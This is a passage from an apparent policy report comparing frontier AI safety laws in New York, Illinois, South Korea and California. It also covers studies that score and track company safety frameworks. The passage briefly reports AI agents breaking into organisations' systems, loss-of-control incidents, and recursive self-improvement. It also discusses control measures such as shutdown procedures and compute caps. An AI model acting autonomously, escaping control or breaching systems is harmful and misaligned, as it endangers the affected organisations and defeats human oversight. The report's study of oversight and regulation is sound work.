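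The draft also defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The company had to report any such event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable.

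### What the amended New York law requires

From 1 January 2027, New York's law requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, follow and publish a framework on the same ten subjects as California's SB 53. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The law does not define how much detail is enough, but the wording makes it easier for New York's Attorney General to argue that a few general paragraphs do not comply.

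New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. But New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident.

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares, so it may be easier to staff than the EU's AI Office, which depends on the general budget. Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years that names its contacts and main owners, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one.

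This works more like a register than a licence. The law does not allow the office to refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will give the public an official record of which developers the state's framework duty covers. California has no such list.

The office's power to make rules is New York's most important addition. The office can require more reporting or publication, for example by making companies send it their frameworks or provide further information after an incident. Under its general power to implement the law, it could probably also explain what counts as a "material modification" of a framework, a term that SB 53 leaves undefined. But its express power to add duties covers only information, so it does not allow the office to set a limit on acceptable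 risk.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. The amended law has no whistleblower protections, though the early draft would have protected employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The act takes most of its definitions and framework duties almost word for word from California's law. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

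The Illinois law's duties begin in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year, and the whistleblower protections apply (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

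The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor need not be an accountant or belong to any licensed profession, but must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's results.

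The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, including whether its framework covers the ten subjects, whether it has followed the framework, and whether it has published the required reports. The auditor does not have to decide whether the thresholds are low enough or the accepted risk is reasonable, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it had followed carefully.

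The audit comes closer to judging quality in its review of internal controls. The auditor must assess these in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its duties. An auditor could find, for example, that the person responsible for safety reviews had no practical way to delay a release. The same section of the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would also have grounds to compare the company's public claims with its internal records.

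The audit does not cover the separate duty to report incidents to the state, but an auditor might find an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its own incident response procedures.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, an auditor could ask OpenAI for the disputed Safeguards Report on misalignment. If none existed, the auditor would have to decide whether the requirement applied and, if so, describe a "material deviation" with the explanation and reasons for it. The Attorney General would then have a reasoned account of the problem from someone who had seen the evidence.

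An auditor would also have access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, including the unredacted text of published documents. It could therefore check a company against the framework in force at the time of an event. This would help with a company like Anthropic, which has withdrawn earlier versions of its compliance document from public view.

### What the public and the state receive

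Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The report covers whether the company has substantially complied, any material deviations, and recommended improvements, which the company does not have to adopt. It also describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Under the Illinois law, the state may see little more than the public does. The company sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and if they ask for access, the company may still redact trade secrets and security information. The early New York draft was stricter, allowing redactions in the state's copy only where federal law required them. Omitted details can change an assessment, as when METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading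 examples that were missing from the public report. The auditor in Illinois would see such examples, but the officials who decide whether to sue might not.

Skipping the audit carries the same penalty as breaking the framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the Attorney General can sue.

### The case for audits and the objections

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. California dropped independent audits from SB 53, so its Attorney General depends on tips and companies' own disclosures. The Illinois audit takes place every year, whether or not anyone has complained, which gives companies a reason to keep better records.

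The most immediate objection to the Illinois audit requirement is that nobody is ready to carry out the audits. The law describes "a profession that does not exist", according to a Chicago Tribune column that the trade journalist Bramwell (2026) posted as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*. Accountants have generally accepted auditing standards for financial statements, but no equivalent standards exist for judging whether a company has properly tested a model's autonomy. Large accounting firms know how to audit but have few experts on frontier models, while groups such as METR have the experts but work on a much smaller scale.

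This objection is serious but not decisive. Legislators left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audit duty, and the law lets an auditor contract with outside experts, so an accounting firm and a specialist laboratory could work together. The auditor's task is also narrower than judging whether a model is safe. Checking that a company ran a promised evaluation before release requires access and persistence more than new science. The first audits will probably be best at such procedural questions and weakest where the framework leaves a judgement to the company, such as whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

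Independence is harder to secure, because the company chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on payment tied to results removes the most obvious pressure, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The law does not require companies to change auditors periodically, and no state body approves their choice. It also leaves unclear whether a laboratory that sells other testing services to a developer has a financial interest in that developer. Publishing the auditor's conflicts of interest helps if readers can still understand them after redaction.

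Cost is a weaker objection to the audits, because the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fee is unlikely to be a heavy burden for them. Staff time and the risk of leaks may concern them more. To limit leaks, the law lets a company require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. If companies use those restrictions too freely, auditors could find it difficult to document a finding.

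Audits may also give companies more reason to write vague frameworks, because an auditor would struggle to find a material deviation from a vague promise. Illinois adopted the audit without the requirement in an early New York draft that outsiders be able to tell whether a company has kept its promises, though the two would have worked better together.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act covers much more than frontier models, including transparency rules for generative AI and separate duties for "high-impact" AI. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be subject to both the high-impact rules and the rules for the most compute-intensive systems.

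The latter rules apply to "high-performance" AI, which the decree defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations in total, nearly the same threshold as the American one. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of these systems may have to adopt a risk management plan and user protection measures that cover the system's whole life, and to report on them.

These duties overlap with the contents of a safety framework, but a company can satisfy a regulator with a risk management plan without making that plan a public promise. The Korean act does not appear to require a company to publish a framework or to penalise it for departing from one. The Midas Project checked OpenAI's conduct against its published framework, and outsiders could not do the same for a company that published none. But a company would have less to gain from making its public promises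 vague, because its legal duties would not depend on them.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that South Korea was the first country to formally establish safety requirements for frontier systems. This is accurate only if we exclude the EU, whose rules for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

### One framework for several laws

A company can meet the framework duties of all three American laws with one document, because the laws list the same ten subjects, define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, and set the same 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material change. The table shows where they differ.

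| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Description of the ten subjects | How the company "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
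| Agency that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the Attorney General |
| Disclosure statement on the company and its owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

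In his comparison of the three laws, published by AEI in October 2026, John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to keep fixed technical limits out of a statute, but a weaker reason to stop at transparency, because an audit of a company's own framework can adapt whenever the company revises it.

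Lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. OpenAI has endorsed this route to national rules, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on safety frameworks.

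"National standard" is the better description for the framework itself. A company can write one document with the detail New York requires, publish it everywhere, and have the Illinois auditor check it. It can also prepare every incident report within 72 hours, because the three definitions of an incident match. One transparency report can serve all three states if its risk summaries use the machine-readable format Illinois requires.

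The company must still send its incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk to each state separately, and file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois on different schedules. To report on internal use less often than every three months, it needs New York's office to agree to the new timetable, whereas California lets the company set a reasonable one itself. Federal rules could replace some of these duties. California and New York would accept a federal system only for incident reports, while Illinois would accept it more broadly, but only if it also required independent audits.

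A framework written only to meet the state laws would not satisfy the EU Code, because it could leave out harmful manipulation, forecasts of future capabilities and measurable risk tiers. The public summary that the Code accepts would also not satisfy the state laws. A company could reuse much of its risk analysis for South Korea, but a document limited to catastrophic risks might not cover the user protection required there.

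Using one document also carries legal risk. The New York and Illinois laws apply in addition to a company's other duties, so from 2028 a single broken promise could lead to penalties in all three states. These could total up to $3 million if it were the company's first violation in each state, and up to $7 million if it were a repeat violation in each. The three attorneys general could also interpret the same ambiguous promise differently, and a ruling by one state's courts would not bind the courts of the other two.

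## How much the frameworks promise and how openly they change

The three American laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so they can hold the company only to what it has promised, and the company can revise its promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced how those commitments changed between versions and how many of the changes companies told readers about.

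### How Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks

The scoring study came out in December 2025, and the researchers later revised it. They adapted risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50 percent if it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100 percent if the coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The overall score is an average weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each criterion.

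One criterion, for example, is whether a company has described the maximum risk it will accept in each area, in words if not in numbers. Meta scored 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The last column of the table uses version dates that Zhu collected up to September 2026.

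| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Replaced since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | No |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | April 2026 |
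| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | No |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | July 2026 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | No |

Companies with similar totals can have quite different frameworks. xAI did fairly well on identifying risks because it sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. But it scored zero on securing its models because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon scored highest on security, at 74 percent, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses.

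The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. Some of the best-scoring provisions may be harder to copy than they look. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in model capability, and a company with less capable models may find an ambitious promise easier to make.

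### The weakest parts

Hardly any company commits to looking for risks that have not yet been identified. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for this, and the others scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the current version has no equivalent.

No company scored above 22 percent for defining the risk it will tolerate. A complete definition would combine a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI describes the scale of the harm but not its probability. Bengio and colleagues compare AI frameworks with aviation and nuclear power, and find that the AI frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

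The weakest measures for reducing risk were those against loss of control, which are meant to provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not use them against its developer or the public. The median score for these measures was 6 percent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic had a clear equivalent of an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

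Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. A company that combined the best governance practices of all twelve would score 75 percent, while the median company scores 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. On risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure these risks well. A legislator could reasonably require the governance practices immediately, but requiring companies to state the probability of a catastrophe might produce poorly supported estimates.

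Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks cannot fill any of these gaps. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but a search for unfamiliar risks is not among them, so California cannot penalise a company that never promised one. The EU Code requires both such a search and measurable risk tiers, so a framework written for the AI Office might score higher than the one the company has published.

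### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores compare companies' written frameworks with an ideal that the researchers themselves call aspirational. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and a company would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. The study gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Companies also earn credit for having a threshold, even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

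Some of the rankings depend on this choice of evidence. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute, which also considers factors such as safety research, rates Google DeepMind higher. Google DeepMind lost points for discretionary wording, such as saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind an earlier edition of these ratings, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its score.

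Six of the twelve companies have since replaced the version that the researchers scored. Anthropic ranked first with version 2.2, which still had the promise to pause that the company made conditional in 2026. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both designated other documents as their frameworks under SB 53, so the two highest scores are a poor guide to what California can enforce.

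### The silent revision rate

Stelling and colleagues compared old and new versions for only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the study. Zhu systematically traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counts any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, as a commitment, and considers a change material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

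Zhu classified each material change by how clearly the company disclosed it in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if the account makes clear that the specific commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. All other changes are classed as silent.

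The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and together they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

- **Strict rate:** (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392, or 64 percent.
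- **Lenient rate:** 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent.

For about a third of the changes, the company identified the area affected but did not say what had changed.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
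| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

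Long explanations were not always complete. Anthropic used about 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and argued openly for loosening its main promises. Its explanation still failed the strict test for 58 of 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

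Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy with the edits marked, but not for version 3.0. Zhu left the five redlined revisions out of the rate, assuming that a redline shows every change, and checked this assumption by tracing one of them in full. The redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, but Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision did not identify two of them.

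Version numbers can also mislead, because companies replaced a file with changed text under the same version label nine times. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement file for version 1.1 narrowed the whole framework's scope, so it no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones.

### Which way the commitments moved

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent (230 of 306) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or to a section of recommendations. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to just under half. Meta's revision, for example, added 57 commitments and weakened or dropped 11, so it would be odd to call it simply a retreat. But counting commitments does not measure their relative importance, and a new promise to write a report does not make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

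Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. So companies mentioned the areas they had weakened about as often as those they had strengthened, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

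In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the threshold for AI-accelerated research covered a model that had sped up AI progress or could do so, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Since version 3.0, published in September 2025, a model reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". The company dropped the figure and the fixed baseline, and the threshold no longer covers models that could speed up progress but haven't been used to do so. The change to the baseline may matter most, because if progress speeds up every year, the "historical" rate could rise with it.

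*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) said that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. Zhu counts the change as partly announced, because readers learned that definitions had changed but not that this definition had become less specific. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that "e.g. 2x" was only an example, but it would be harder to explain the loss of the baseline that way.

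Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) strengthened other parts of the framework but did not restore the figure or the baseline. It added lower capability levels to catch less extreme risks earlier, and it raised the recommended security for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This revision has the lowest strict rate in the table. Even so, the company identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings in its account of the changes.

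The law can also give a company a reason to promise less. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, which matches the yearly reviews in SB 53 and the EU Code. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but doesn't say that the reviews had become less frequent.

### xAI's missing accounts

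xAI has revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no changelog, version history or announcement for any of the revisions. A rate of undisclosed change needs a disclosure to compare with, so xAI's 88 material changes do not count towards the 64 percent. Treating all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Some of the changes were substantial. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and that the final version of August 2025 did not. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In June 2026, xAI replaced another measurable limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on one test, with a general statement about acceptable risk.

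That last revision came after SB 53 took effect. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer and the revision was a material modification, the company should have published a justification. No court or official is known to have considered the question.

### Whether the law has made a difference

The strict rate of silent changes was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. This comparison is a weak test of the law because more than a third of the later changes come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is not its SB 53 framework, so the duty to justify changes may not have applied to them. The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office a changelog, but Zhu could measure only what they told the public.

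The wording of the laws is a better reason for doubt. SB 53 requires a company to justify a revision, but the company can do so in general terms without listing what it changed. A line such as "we sharpened our definitions" might also satisfy the Code's changelog requirement.

### How reliable the figures are

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding for Zhu, who wrote the rules, made the final decisions on disputed cases and already had a hypothesis about the result. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a company had announced a change was only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Relying on Anthropic's models is also a weakness because the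 study includes Anthropic's framework, though Zhu published every passage and code so that others can check them.

The lenient rate is less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. If a whole section of a framework counts as announced once the company has announced any change in it, the strict rate drops to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has measured how openly companies in other regulated industries revise such documents, so there is nothing to compare these figures with.

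Judging commitments one at a time can also exaggerate what was lost. Zhu records that in 2024 Anthropic silently replaced one promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But another passage in version 2.2 of the policy still contained a promise to pause training until security was adequate. The general finding that accounts of the changes are incomplete is safer than any single percentage, because anyone can confirm examples such as Google DeepMind's by comparing two short passages.

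### A duty to list the changes

Zhu proposes that the law should require a company to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The list would also help the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, since an auditor who reads only the current version would use any already weakened commitments as the baseline.

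Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy this duty, but that seems too lenient. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 showed all five changes, but the company did not state the direction of two of them in anything it published. A company could also hide one important deletion among hundreds of punctuation corrections. A redline with a short list of changes would work better, provided the company also kept its old versions online.

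The main argument against making frameworks harder to revise is that they have to change as the evidence does. Google DeepMind expects its own to "evolve substantially" as understanding of the risks improves. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that has to publish a list headed "weakened" might keep a bad test to avoid bad press. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn, but it is much less suitable when outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the framework.

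This is a strong argument against freezing frameworks, but it gives companies little reason not to list their changes, since they would remain free to make them. A company's staff must already know what they altered, and producing a redline takes minutes. If the evidence justifies a weaker commitment, the company can explain why next to that change in the list, where readers can judge the reason. SB 53 already requires companies to give the reason, which is harder to write than the list.

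Deciding which changes belong on the list is a more practical difficulty. Zhu's coders disagreed about some changes even with detailed rules, so a company that left one out in good faith should probably have a chance to correct the list before it faces a penalty. Companies would also have more reason to make vague promises, since these seldom need material changes.

A list of changes also wouldn't stop a company from openly weakening its framework. In its new framework, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its High threshold. Meta stated this plainly in its changelog, so it would have met the proposed duty on that point. A law would have to address the threshold itself to prevent the change.

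## Proposals for standards set by government

On 18 November 2026, California officials proposed that the state set minimum safety standards for AI companies, which until then had largely decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Governor Gavin Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington, and legislators introduced two major bills based on it less than three weeks later. Companies would still write frameworks, but the state could require more than a company had promised.

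### The November report

Newsom ordered the report in September, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his executive order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch". The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

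The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), begins with the recommendation that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models.

Companies would have to report more safety incidents and prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Its effectiveness would depend on the company's own systems, and it would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

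The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI read this as a ban, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions. A ban would apply from the start, but the official summary describes only a power to cap, which officials might never use.

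Someone would also have to write the baseline standards. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, described the recommendation as authority to create mandatory minimum standards. The hardest decisions, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much, would come after the law had passed.

### What would remain of SB 53

The report builds on California's SB 53. Large developers would probably still have to publish and follow a framework, since AB 1, the bill closest to the report, keeps that duty. But a developer could no longer set its framework's minimum requirements alone. Outside testing would also become compulsory, whereas under SB 53 a company only has to describe it.

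The definition of a large developer would also change. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, welcomed the idea that a company could qualify by spending heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. The strictest rules would then also apply to well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

Bullock pointed out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the outside evaluators and who pays them. Under Illinois's audit law, the company does both. If the state chose the evaluators and charged the companies a fee, an evaluator would not depend on a company's goodwill for its next contract.

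### SB 813 and AB 1405

California had already begun preparing for independent checks. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It provides for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. The state sets the qualifications and standards for these organisations, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. In his September order, Newsom told state agencies to implement both laws faster.

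The two laws help to create a supply of evaluators but do not yet create demand for them. CIO Dive described a system like California's as the first step if audits or tests later became compulsory. It also reported an expert's view that safety auditing works best against defined expectations. That view supports the November proposal, because an evaluator can check little against a vague company framework.

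An earlier version of SB 813, which a California Assembly committee analysed, distinguished minimum from advanced safety standards. A state could then require every developer to meet the minimum standards and still recognise companies that do more. If there were only minimum standards, a company might treat them as its target.

Confidentiality may limit how much auditors can tell the public. According to a California Senate committee's analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 imposed a duty of confidentiality on auditors, with exceptions that included answering a subpoena or an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. Under such a rule, a regulator might have to know what to ask before it could learn what an auditor had found. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of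 mandatory AI audits.

### AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53

California's new legislative session opened on 7 December 2026 with more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). AB 1 and SB 27 matter most for safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills.

AB 1 would turn SB 53 into the ASSURE Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, explains in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it adds substantive requirements, embedded evaluators (outside testers who work within the company) and enforcement powers to the existing transparency rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of both bills, that AB 1 also lowers the computing threshold and treats recursive self-improvement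 as a catastrophic risk.

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Company-written framework | Required | Still required |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | 10²⁵ training operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | The company describes its approach | Compulsory before internal use and before release |
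| Outside evaluators | The company discloses how far they took part | The state assigns evaluators to large developers |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services can suspend training, use or release |

The new threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act, which the EU Code's drafters feared would soon cover hundreds of models. AB 1 reduces that problem by applying its strongest requirements only to companies that spend heavily on research.

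AB 1 would make the wording of a company's own safety framework less important. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework did not require a certain safeguards report. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to assess the model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, regardless of its framework, and a state-assigned evaluator could have seen the assessment. Unless the state adds specific standards, the company would still make the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable, though the bill would let officials overrule it in an emergency.

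AB 1 also broadens the definition of a reportable incident to cover the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. Bauer-Kahan argues that the public has learned of such cases largely because companies chose to reveal them. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. His office also continues to monitor compliance with SB 53. If companies had to report incidents within 24 hours, the state might be able to help contain an attack as well as punish carelessness afterward through a lawsuit.

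### SB 27, which would limit computing power

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, depends far less on company frameworks. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.

The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power that a company uses for frontier research, require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The bill targets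 the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

If the state caps the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, the company could still speed up research by adding chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 40 percent of them, or 40,000, for research. If it doubles its total to 200,000 chips, the same cap allows 80,000. To hold research at 40,000 chips, the state would have to cut the share to 20 percent. Mowshowitz reports that the bill could also allow absolute limits on how far or how fast capabilities advance, which would avoid this problem but would require officials to measure capabilities.

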